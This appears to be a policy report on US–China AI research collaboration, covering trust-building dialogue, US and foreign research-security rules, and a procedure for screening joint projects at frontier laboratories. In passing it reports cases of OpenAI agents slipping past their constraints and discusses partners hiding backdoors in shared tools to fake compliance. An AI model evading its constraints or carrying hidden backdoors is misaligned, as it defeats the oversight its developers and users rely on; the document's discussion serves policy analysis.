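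This weakens the claim that dialogue builds trust, since people who suspect each other of collecting intelligence will say less. Dialogue can still be useful, because each side may accept being observed in exchange for learning about the other, and a government that knows roughly what capabilities its rival has is less likely to panic about them. This exchange favours whichever side has less to hide or knows less to begin with.

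The United States may have more to learn from personal contact than it used to. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Americans studying in China has fallen from about 11,000 in 2019 to fewer than 2,000. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell by 29% between 2019–20 and 2024–25, but was still 265,919. China therefore has far more people who know the other country at first hand, and a formal dialogue does more to replace lost contact for Americans than for Chinese.

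### Safety work that also raises capability

Some safety research makes models more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. If American and Chinese researchers had developed the method together as safety research, they would have spread one of the most commercially valuable techniques of the decade. Safety tests carry a similar risk, because developers can also train models on a good set of hacking problems.

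Zhang and Du reply that the United States can cooperate on safety without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing its own work. They mean narrow tasks, such as containing a cyberattack by AI agents before it spreads through software that both countries use. Two Fudan University researchers whose work Chen describes also recommend narrower areas of collaboration with clear boundaries. Bucknall and colleagues go further by assessing how much different types of safety research could help a rival. The seismometers in Kazakhstan show that such a boundary is possible, but it was easier to draw there because detecting an explosion takes different skills from designing a bomb. The people who test a frontier model often know how to improve it.

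### How this compares with the evidence on diffusion

The evidence that joint research builds trust is much weaker than the evidence on diffusion. Aghion and colleagues had tens of thousands of researchers to study and a control group, while anyone studying trust between AI powers has only one pair of rivals, a handful of channels and no comparison group. Most descriptions of the dialogues come from people who take part in them or want more of them.

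The quality of the evidence also varies between the four benefits. Joint testing by allied institutes is decent evidence that technical people can agree on methods. Former officials say they learn from talks, which is believable but untested. There is no public record of anyone using a US–China contact to defuse an AI incident, and no known decision by a frontier laboratory or by either government can be traced to joint safety research.

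A lack of recorded successes counts less against a crisis channel than against the other benefits. Suppose a serious US–China AI incident has a 5% chance of happening in any year. The chance of no such incident in the seven years since the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began is then 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so even an excellent channel would probably have had no incident to handle. Incidents have recently become more likely, as Zhang and Du argue from cases in which OpenAI's agents slipped past their constraints. The official alert channel could therefore provide better evidence within a few years, if the two governments practise using it and publish how many alerts they send and how quickly the other side answers.

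## What government research-security rules restrict

Governments limit joint research mainly through research-security rules, which aim to stop foreign states from misusing, taking or steering research. In the United States, these rules apply under different conditions, so a professor and a company engineer can share the same information with the same Chinese colleague, and only one of them may be breaking a rule.

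| Instrument | What triggers it | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant condition | Spending public money on a banned activity, or hiding foreign ties | Whoever takes the grant |
| Restricted-entity list | A partner's name on the list | Depends on which laws and grants refer to the list |
| Export control | Releasing controlled technology to a foreign country or citizen | Everyone, including companies |

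### When sharing counts as an export

US export rules can apply to technology that never leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. People with US permanent residence or asylum are exempt.

Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on the technology. Know-how for making advanced chips often requires a licence for China, but methods for training neural networks have mostly stayed off the Commerce Department's control list. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

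Fundamental research is exempt from these controls. A 1985 presidential directive defined it as research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The Pentagon still uses this definition in its guide for grant reviewers (Department of War, 2026). A university group that plans to publish a new training method can therefore discuss it with a Chinese student at every stage. The exemption doesn't cover equipment or a company's confidential code that the group uses, and the group can lose the exemption by giving a sponsor the power to block publication.

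The exemption protects what researchers intend to publish, so it does not clearly cover tacit knowledge. But in practice, universities usually treat the whole project as exempt.

### The Pentagon's list

Because export controls do not cover most university research, the US government uses conditions on its own grants instead. The main list it uses for this is the Section 1286 list, named after part of a 2018 defence law. It covers 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran that the Department of War considers likely to help misappropriate US-funded research. Of these, 88 are in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026).

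The list began with military academies and universities close to China's defence industry and expanded to civilian universities in 2025. The University of Illinois told its researchers that the update of 23 July 2026 added more than 25 institutions. Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong universities were among them.

Since fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to fund fundamental research that involves a listed institution, its employees or its equipment, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. Congress put the core of this ban into law, and a senior official can waive it for a single grant on national security grounds. The Pentagon then went further than the law required. Its guide for reviewers used four lists in 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*,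 and uses 13 in 2026. These include the Commerce Department's Entity List, which covers Huawei, and a list of "Chinese military companies" that includes the search company Baidu.

Under the guide, reviewers must reject a proposal for joint research with a listed institution. If the applicant has only co-written a paper with someone there in the past five years, the Pentagon can still fund the project but must require safeguards. Reviewers use the lists in force on the day of the review, so a 2023 paper with a Fudan scientist now counts, even though Fudan was added to the list three years later.

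In August 2026 the Pentagon gave 30 leading universities two weeks to audit their foreign partnerships or risk losing federal funding (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). By 19 October the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities, according to the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026). That is about three per university, which is few compared with the thousands of joint US–China papers published each year in AI alone. But the total doesn't include projects that researchers decided not to start.

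### The National Science Foundation's plan

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for about a quarter of federally funded basic research at American universities, so a ban there would affect many more people. In its letter *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (8 July 2026), NSF announced that it would bar the use of its funds for work with listed entities or their employees. It would also bar senior researchers on a grant from holding a post at a listed entity or accepting its funding during the grant. The researchers and their university would have to certify compliance when they applied.

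Ohio State University explains that the plan covers 12 lists and replaces a system in which NSF judged risky partnerships case by case. NSF intends the ban to start in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, but its letter gives no exact date, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*.

The ban was still a proposal on 4 December. That day, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the NSF had dropped some of its most controversial grant proposals but kept limits on foreign partnerships.

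### Whether Congress has gone further

Congress has written the Pentagon ban into law but, as of mid-October 2026, has not extended it to the whole government. The American Institute of Physics reports that the defence law for fiscal 2026 left out the SAFE Research Act. That bill would have denied federal grants to researchers with ties to a "hostile foreign entity", in some cases for five years after the tie ended.

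John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, then introduced the government-wide SIRA Act and proposed adding its contents to the 2027 defence bill, according to NAICU's *Washington Update*. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had passed separate versions of that bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. On 19 October Moolenaar's committee was still urging Congress to pass SIRA. The Senate version of the defence bill would make the Pentagon's research-security programme permanent. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), it would also require universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to have a chief research security officer.

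The White House budget office has proposed a broader restriction than any of these. Its draft rule of 29 May would stop federal grants from supporting collaboration with whole countries, including those the US considers adversaries, unless a law or a political appointee allows it. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) describes how one Chinese member of a consortium might force federally funded Americans to leave while the other members carried on. The Senate later passed a stopgap funding bill that would block the rule until 11 December, China Daily reports.

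The draft rule might also bring export controls back into universities. The campaign group Stand Up for Science argues that research under such restrictions would no longer qualify as fundamental research, which is exempt from those controls. A professor might then need a licence to discuss some federally funded work with a foreign student, even if the student had no ties to a listed institution. This is an advocate's reading of an unfinished rule, but the risk is plausible because the exemption depends on researchers being free of certain security restrictions.

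### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, NeurIPS, a privately run AI conference, stated in its handbook for that year's meeting that it could not provide services such as peer review and publication to institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered far more organisations, including Huawei, than the law required the conference to exclude.

Chinese researchers objected, and some refused to review papers. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed body, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS and would no longer count that year's papers from the conference when judging funding applications.

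The organisers apologised within days. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and limited the rule to the Treasury's list of people and organisations whose assets are frozen. That list is much shorter and includes terrorist groups and criminal networks.

In 2019, the engineering society IEEE similarly barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then reversed itself a few days later. In both cases, an organisation with little to gain from testing the limits of the law initially excluded more people than it had to. Universities facing the new grant rules have the same incentive to exclude more people than the rules require. A ban at NeurIPS would have done little to slow diffusion, since Chinese authors submit work there to publish it.

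### How Britain and China do it

Britain relies less on public lists. Citizens of most countries outside Europe, apart from a few close allies, need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they do postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects. This lets the government refuse a person before any sharing takes place. Universities can also get confidential advice on a proposed partnership from a government team set up in 2021. Officials can consider the details of a project, but a university may not know in advance what officials will object to, and outsiders can't check whether they treat similar cases alike.

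Britain can also intervene in deals. In July 2022 ministers used the National Security and Investment Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. That decision concerned a specific technology and recipient, whereas the American grant rules depend mainly on the recipient's name. British export controls exempt basic scientific research too.

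China also restricts the flow of technology and research to foreigners. Its 2020 export control law covers transfers to foreigners by Chinese citizens and organisations, much like the American rule on deemed exports. That year the government added several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, including the personalised recommendation methods behind apps such as TikTok. Since 2023 it has limited foreign access to some Chinese academic databases.

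China also controls the movement of people more directly than the United States does. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to America. If tacit knowledge spreads mainly when people move, warning a hundred engineers at frontier companies not to travel may limit its spread more than banning thousands of joint university papers.

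### The fit between rule and risk

Most know-how for building frontier systems belongs to private companies, while the new American rules apply to public money, most of which goes to universities. Six cases show what this means in practice:

| Case | Treatment under US rules |
| --- | --- |
| A professor seeks a Pentagon grant for joint work with Fudan | Refused unless an official grants a waiver |
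| The professor wrote a paper with a Fudan scientist three years ago | Funding possible, with safeguards |
| The professor uses private money for an open paper with Fudan | Generally allowed |
| A company engineer in California explains a secret training method to a Chinese colleague | Usually no licence needed |
| The colleague then takes a job in Beijing | Trade-secret law and contracts apply, but they are hard to enforce |
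| The company publishes a model's weights | Generally allowed, because published technology is exempt |

The rules are strictest for the item in the first row, although the items in the fourth and fifth rows probably do more to spread frontier capabilities. No rule on research grants would have stopped Linwei Ding, the convicted Google engineer.

University research sometimes matters at the frontier. FlashAttention, which came largely from Stanford in 2022, uses a chip's memory more efficiently, and many developers of large models adopted it. But its inventors published the method and code, so a Chinese co-author would have had them only slightly before everyone else.

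The Section 1286 list is also a poor guide to who works on frontier AI in China. It omits Peking and Zhejiang universities and all of Tsinghua except its Center for International Security and Strategy, although researchers at Tsinghua and Peking helped develop the training method behind DeepSeek's R1. The center is Brookings' partner in the longest-running US–China dialogue on AI. The funding ban doesn't apply to the dialogue, which private foundations pay for. However, the Pentagon warns researchers that working with anyone at a listed institution could harm their chances of federal funding, which may discourage American academics from taking part.

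The other lists are more relevant to the AI industry because they include Huawei, Baidu and the large language model developer Zhipu. NSF's plan would therefore bar researchers from using its grants to work with some of the Chinese companies most able to use what they learned. That part of the plan is better targeted at the risk than the ban on universities.

The rules are still useful because they were mostly written with weapons in mind. A joint project on missile materials could matter a great deal to the Chinese military even if it had no connection to AI. But the collaboration they restrict probably saves a leading Chinese laboratory little time, so the rules are unlikely to do much to slow the spread of frontier AI.

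### Broad lists or narrow ones

Supporters of broad lists argue that China's civilian universities also serve its military. The research firm Kharon found that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had worked on hypersonic weapons while the university kept joint institutes with American partners. At least five of the university's schools hold licences for military-quality work. Fudan University partners with a chip company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2025 for supplying the Chinese military.

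Narrow lists are also easy to get round. The Section 1286 list includes a defence laboratory at Shenzhen University but not the university, so a scientist with posts at both could give only the university as their affiliation on a paper. The list gives eight other names for a single laboratory at the North University of China, which shows how hard such places are to track. Listing a whole university, as the Pentagon has also done with North University, removes the affiliation loophole.

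Joint research can also pass on tacit knowledge, which strengthens the argument. The Diplomat's *Why Is the US Defense Department Funding China’s Military Research* (2025) cites a Navy-funded study of mission planning for drone swarms. Researchers at the University of Texas wrote it with colleagues at a Chinese defence university that had been on the Entity List since 2001. The Chinese partners learned how the Americans chose their decision-making model, as well as the study's results. The case shows that the Entity List alone doesn't prevent joint research, but it doesn't show how long the Chinese team would have needed to learn the same things elsewhere.

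The House Select Committee on China found more than 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners, about 800 of them with defence entities (*New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money*, 2025). These figures support at least restricting collaboration with a list of defence institutions. They give weaker support to a broader list, since over 40% of the papers had no direct defence partner and the committee counted papers without measuring the harm they caused.

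Critics object that most of the thousands of researchers at a large university do no military work. Listing Fudan affects its linguists as well as its chip designers. Hu (2026), in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, adds that most of the lists were created for other purposes. The list of Chinese military companies, for example, was meant to keep those companies out of the Pentagon's supply chain. This doesn't make the ban unlawful, since an agency can set conditions on its own grants, but it explains why the lists fit the risk badly.

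The choice depends on how much damage a harmful project does compared with the good done by a harmless one. Suppose American universities plan 100 joint projects with China, of which five would help its military or its frontier AI companies:

| | Harmful projects stopped (of 5) | Harmless projects stopped (of 95) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow list | 2 | 5 |
| Broad list | 4 | 45 |

The broad list stops two more harmful projects than the narrow one, but it also stops 40 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if a harmful project does at least 20 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. That is easy to believe of work on missile guidance, but much harder to believe of an AI paper that will be online within months, especially as losing partners has also reduced the quality of research in both countries.

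Reviewing each project separately, as NSF used to do, could in principle work better than either list. But reviewers see only what applicants disclose. *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), from Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China, describes more than 700 pages of records from NSF investigations that the committee published in October 2026, some of them about researchers who had hidden Chinese posts or payments. A researcher willing to hide a post at Fudan could also sign a false certificate, so the government needs investigators to catch such people whichever kind of list it uses.

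## Setting collaboration rules at a frontier laboratory

Government rules mostly restrict publicly funded research, so a frontier company usually decides for itself whether to share its know-how with a foreign partner. It needs someone to approve or refuse each joint project. That person needs to know the laboratory's existing rules, find out what the partner could learn, estimate how much sooner the partner would gain a capability, weigh that against the project's value for safety, and set conditions. The company's lawyers should first check whether the project is legal, since an illegal project doesn't need screening.

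### What the laboratories do now

Anthropic bars customers in countries such as China from using its models. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based there. Anthropic's reason is that the law in those countries can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer.

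An approver can apply the same test to a research partner, but has to trace the whole chain of owners. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore company that owns 60% of a London laboratory, the Beijing company's stake in the laboratory is only 36%, but it controls both the Singapore company and the laboratory. Anthropic's rule is about control, so the London laboratory should probably count as Chinese.

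Laboratories have also quickly expanded staff vetting. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, according to figures cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic monitors its staff for insider risks and that people have applied for jobs there under false identities. The company's safety policy now requires protection against insiders, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi).

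In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

Laboratories keep some secrets from most of their own employees. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only pre-approved staff could discuss it in shared office areas, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. The company has also disconnected some of its systems from outside networks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the extra secrecy made it harder for teams to work together. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, Constantin writes. This separation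 makes joint projects safer, because employees can't pass on secrets they never learned.

Outside safety researchers get access mainly through formal arrangements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with the American and British government testing bodies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on how the company selects external reviewers and what access they get, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on advice from outside experts. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI gives trusted users tiered access to more capable and less restricted models, with stricter vetting for the more powerful ones.

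Contact with Chinese safety researchers is less formal. Focal News' *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a Beijing group met OpenAI employees in October to discuss China's approach to safety and whether countries could work together to slow advanced AI. Nobody has reported joint research resulting from the meeting.

Publication limits are the hardest rules for outsiders to see. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework has a section on which research papers staff may publish. The approver should therefore ask research managers to state in writing which methods are secret and which they plan to publish.

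### Screening for four risks

The applicant should first list every dataset, model, machine, document and employee that the partner would encounter, and what a good engineer could learn from each. The list includes employees because people pass on tacit knowledge in conversation. The approver can then check the list against the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify in joint safety research between rivals.

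A project may advance the global frontier by making the best systems more capable, which matters even if no rival gains an advantage. Safety and capability often improve together, and a safety method can also make a previously unfit model fit to release.

A project may also help the rival more than the laboratory, either through its results or through knowledge and equipment that the rival uses during the project. If a project raises both sides' best models by five points on a test, the frontier advances but the gap stays the same. If it raises the laboratory's model by one point and the rival's by five, the gap narrows by four points.

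Joint work can expose sensitive information about more than AI. For example, researchers may need to know where a country's computer networks are weak to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to them.

Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or diverting computing power lent for safety experiments to other uses.

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of safety research on these risks:

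| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

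Verification suits collaboration because it confirms a claim already made. Checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset only settles a yes-or-no question, whereas finding out what data the developer used would reveal something new. The two sides can also agree in advance on what a check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory using sensors with a resolution they had agreed on beforehand. Rivals also have a special reason to develop verification tools together, since each side will trust a tool more if it helped build the tool.

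Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its hardware and security, and a partner might build a flaw into the tools so that it can fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find such flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a company should report about one. They mostly record what both sides already know, and people can write them without access to a model. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries.

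Shared infrastructure is riskier because the same computers and software can serve many purposes, including training a more capable model. Evaluations are riskier partly because of elicitation, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, helps testers, but it also improves the model's answers for everyone else, and developers have built the instruction into some reasoning models.

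The ratings are a limited guide to which projects to approve. They are qualitative, and Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of each area or recommend avoiding the riskier two. They also apply to whole areas rather than individual projects. A verification project that lets visitors into the laboratory's main computing cluster could easily reveal more than an evaluation project that uses published multiple-choice questions.

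### Comparing the traffic-light guidelines

Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, offer a different screen, intended mainly for universities. They sort research fields into green (open to everyone), yellow (possible with care) and red (classified or closed to foreigners), using three questions from the US National Academies about what kind of harm the work could cause, how likely it is and how serious it would be. A field is green if all three risks are low and yellow if at least one is elevated. It is red if two or more are high, or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic.

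Wagner and Simon provisionally put AI in red because two or more of its risks are "elevated", but their rule requires those risks to be high, so on a strict reading AI could be yellow. They call the scheme a working hypothesis and expect experts to divide AI further, perhaps moving theoretical machine learning to yellow or green while keeping military targeting in red.

Moving a field to yellow might not open it to Chinese partners. In one place, the guidelines limit yellow-tier collaboration to allies, on projects that researchers register with an approved body. Elsewhere, they mark many yellow fields for case-by-case scrutiny and urge Americans to seek out Chinese partners where China leads. A laboratory that adopted the scheme would have to choose which version to follow.

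A bigger problem for an approver is that one project can fit several fields. A study of how to measure computing use falls under AI, which is red, but also under measurement standards, which are green. A paper on training efficiency also falls under AI, but the applicant could call it research on algorithms for supercomputers, which is yellow, even though the partner would learn the same things from it.

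The guidelines do add two useful things to the four risks. They separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be, and an approver can record both for each risk. They also propose that a third party keep a register of sensitive collaborations, listing the partner and general topic but no research details. The register's rules would forbid using its records for enforcement, which might make researchers more willing to register.

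### Putting numbers on a proposal

Neither framework estimates effects in months, so all the figures in this part are invented. The counterfactual speed-up measures what the partner gains, and a similar calculation can measure what safety gains:

safety value = chance that someone adopts the result × months sooner it arrives because of the project

The approver then needs an exchange rate, the number of months of earlier safety work that the laboratory wants in return for each month the partner gains. The project passes if:

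safety value > exchange rate × speed-up

The laboratory's leaders should set the rate before they see any proposals, because otherwise the approver can choose one that gives the answer they want. The examples use a rate of 2. This calculation doesn't work for exposed government secrets or hidden backdoors, so the approver should refuse a proposal if conditions can't deal with those dangers.

In each example, an American laboratory would work with a Chinese university that has close ties to a leading Chinese AI company. The approver assumes that everything the university learns will reach the company.

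| Proposal | Speed-up in months | Cost at a rate of 2 | Safety value in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifying computing use, on rented machines | 0 | 0 | 0.24–4.8 |
| Verifying computing use, on the laboratory's cluster | 0–0.5 | 0–1 | 0.24–4.8 |
| Testing protocol, with elicitation techniques | 1–4 | 2–8 | 0.6–3.6 |
| Testing protocol, reporting rules only | 0–0.25 | 0–0.5 | 0.3–1.8 |
| Paper on training efficiency | 0–3.1 | 0–6.2 | 0–0.2 |

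### A study of how to verify computing use

The researchers want to find a way to check how much computation a training run used without seeing the model or its data. Any agreement to limit very large training runs would need such a check.

Governments may never make such an agreement, so the chance that anyone uses the method is perhaps 2–20%. If they do, a method that both countries helped to build might come into use 12–24 months sooner than one they had to negotiate from scratch. The expected safety value is therefore between 0.24 months (0.02 × 12) and 4.8 months (0.2 × 24).

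Knowing how to measure a training run doesn't help anyone carry one out. But if the team tries its method on the laboratory's own cluster, the visitors may see how the laboratory keeps thousands of chips busy, and that knowledge could save the Chinese company up to half a month.

The answer depends on where the tests take place. If they run on rented machines, the laboratory loses nothing, so even the lowest safety value is enough to justify the project. If they run on the laboratory's own cluster, it could lose a month. If the method would arrive 18 months sooner, the project would need at least a 5.6% chance of adoption (1 ÷ 18), and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely.

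The approver should therefore allow the study on rented machines. A method that works on those machines may fail on a much larger system, but the laboratory can run the finished code on its own cluster and tell the partner only whether it worked.

### A shared protocol for testing dangerous capabilities

In this case, the partners want developers in both countries to test models for hacking ability in the same way. The work is largely an evaluation project, although its title suggests a protocol, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as low-risk. Besides a protocol, the draft contains elicitation techniques and a set of unpublished hacking problems.

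The Chinese company could use the techniques to get better performance from its models and could train on the problems. The approver estimates that this would speed up its work by 1–4 months, which counts as 2–8 months against the project. There is a 10–30% chance that developers or regulators in both countries adopt the protocol, 6–12 months sooner than they would otherwise have agreed on one, so the safety value is 0.6–3.6 months. The project passes only if the speed-up is toward the low end of its range and the safety value is toward the high end.

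The speed-up from sharing elicitation techniques depends on how much the partner already knows about elicitation. The laboratory can check this by asking both teams to run the same open-weight model on the same public test. If the laboratory scores 60% and the university scores 58%, the university has little left to learn, so the speed-up is close to zero and the techniques can stay in the protocol. If the university scores 35%, it could learn a lot from them.

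In the second case, the approver can offer a shorter protocol that covers only how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, how to score it and which results call for outside review. This version is less useful because a developer that tests badly may wrongly conclude that its model is harmless. Suppose this halves the safety value to 0.3–1.8 months. The harm falls much further, to 0–0.5 months, so the shorter protocol passes on most combinations of these figures.

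### A joint paper on training efficiency

The laboratory has found a way to cut the computing needed for a given result by 30%, and one of its researchers wants to develop it further with the university. Suppose, as in the earlier example about computing power, that general progress halves the requirement every six months and that the Chinese company would have enough chips for some new capability in month 12. The method saves it:

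6 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.7) = 3.1 months

The company would then gain the capability in month 8.9. But if the laboratory was going to publish the method by then anyway, the company would have the method in time without the project, so the speed-up would be zero. The safety value is close to zero in either case, although cheaper training might let safety researchers run a few more experiments.

The approver should refuse joint work on a method that the laboratory would otherwise keep secret. If research managers have already decided to publish the method, the laboratory should release the paper first and then start the joint work from the public version. If the work began before publication, the partner would spend months hearing about failed runs and related tricks that the laboratory never meant to share.

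A laboratory that worries more about rivals might set the exchange rate at 10. The verification study on rented machines would still pass, and a secret efficiency method would still fail. The shorter testing protocol would become doubtful, since its harm could equal up to 2.5 months and its benefit at most 1.8. People who disagree strongly about China can therefore agree on some projects, provided they agree on what the partner would learn.

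### Conditions for approved work

The simplest condition is to use only public data and open-weight models. Because the best open-weight models are now Chinese, an American laboratory can use one of them without giving a Chinese partner anything new. The results may not hold for the laboratory's own stronger models, but its staff can repeat the experiments on those models privately and share the conclusion if it is safe to do so.

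Joint work should also take place on separate computers with no connection to the laboratory's internal network. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* would make a reasonable template. It requires suppliers to encrypt their machines, disable or strictly control removable storage, and keep a current list of everyone with access. The project's machines shouldn't run the laboratory's unreleased models either, because a model can produce sensitive information on request even if nobody has stored it in a file. For staff who do use such models, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommends logging what they ask and what the models answer.

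To limit the spread of tacit knowledge, the laboratory has to choose carefully who works on the project, because people can pass on that knowledge in conversation even when the project uses separate computers. An employee who has never worked on large training runs can explain how to verify one without revealing how the laboratory keeps its own runs from failing.

Before publication, someone from outside the project should check the paper, code and slides for secrets. The partner will already know what is in the draft, so this check mainly protects against other readers. The laboratory should have the right to remove only its own confidential information, within, say, 30 days. If the laboratory could block publication altogether, it might suppress unwelcome findings about safety, and a university partner in the United States could lose its exemption from export controls.

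Each project also needs an end date on which the partner's access stops automatically. To continue, the applicant has to go through the screen again, because a study that began by measuring training runs may have drifted into making them faster, or a university spin-off may have found a new owner. The closing review should compare what the partner learned with what the approver had predicted, and somebody should check a year later whether the same knowledge has become public. After a few dozen projects, the laboratory would know how accurate its estimates are.

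### How the procedure fails

Judging people by nationality is an easy mistake to make because nationality is easy to check. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Its foreign employees also lost access. On 26 June the department sent a second letter exempting those employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026), and the government lifted the controls four days later.

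Just Security cites an estimate that in 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It recommends vetting people according to how much harm their access would let them do, and looking at conduct such as regular travel to a country of concern or continuing business ties there. Most employees would need only basic checks. Those who use unreleased models would need closer checks, and the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would need the closest.

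Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 employees, half of them foreign, and 40 people can copy the weights, 20 of them American. Barring foreigners from frontier work would remove 1,000 people and leave the 20 Americans unexamined. Carefully vetting all 40 would cover everyone who could do the most damage. A nationality check also wouldn't stop a spy with a false American identity. Export law sometimes depends on nationality, and the approver has to follow it in those cases, but shouldn't add nationality restrictions to work that the law leaves open.

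Counting joint papers is another mistake, because the count doesn't show how much secret information a laboratory has revealed. A laboratory might write ten papers with Chinese researchers about open-weight models without revealing any secrets, or write one that gives away a training method. A count also misses capabilities that spread without collaboration. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models. An annual report would be more useful if it listed the secrets each partner could have seen and when the laboratory expected each to become public.

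A safety purpose may also lead approvers to accept work that raises capability, even when applicants are honest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have passed any review based only on the researchers' aims. The approver should ask an engineer who trains models but isn't involved in the project what they would do with the results if they worked for the rival. If the engineer would use them to train a better model, the proposal needs the same treatment as the efficiency paper. Sometimes the partners can split the work, sharing a way to detect a fault while each develops its own fix.

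The opposite failure is to refuse everything. An approver may lose their job over a leak, but nobody will blame them for a useful project that never took place. A policy of refusal also gives up much more than any single refusal seems to. If ten verification studies each have an independent 5% chance of producing a check that governments use, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

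When a laboratory refuses a joint project, its employees will still meet foreign researchers at conferences and in private, where the laboratory sets no conditions and keeps no records. An approver who turns a project down should therefore say what change would make it acceptable, and record the safety benefit lost so that the laboratory can review its refusals each year.

### Objections from the security side

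The estimates are guesses, as some security officials will point out, and an enthusiastic applicant will always guess low, so someone outside the project should make them. But an approver who simply says yes or no is guessing about the same things, and leaves no record that anyone can check later.

They may add that Chinese researchers can't refuse their government, however trustworthy they are as individuals. The procedure already allows for this by assuming that everything the partner learns will reach a leading Chinese company. If a project is acceptable under that assumption, the partner's loyalty hardly matters to the speed-up. Loyalty still matters because a partner could insert a backdoor. A public search for flaws reduces that risk but might miss a well-hidden one.

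Small leaks are a more serious worry. Twelve projects that each save a rival a quarter of a month could together save it three months, which is about how far the best Chinese model trails on well-known tests. The true total may be lower, because two projects can reveal the same thing, or higher, because a rival can combine pieces that seemed harmless separately. The laboratory should keep a running total of the time saved for each partner, set an annual limit, and have one person review all of a partner's projects together.

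### Objections from the openness side

Those who favour openness can object that any screen will reflect the fears of the people who run it. In *Balancing Research Security and Openness* (Issues in Science and Technology), a researcher at a Max Planck Institute in Berlin argues that restrictions stem from a lack of reliable information about China, because the most alarming accounts get the most attention. The researcher wants informed case-by-case reviews instead, but admits they are slow and need money. An approver should therefore consult people who read Chinese and know the partner's field, since a name on a list is little guide to what a particular group does.

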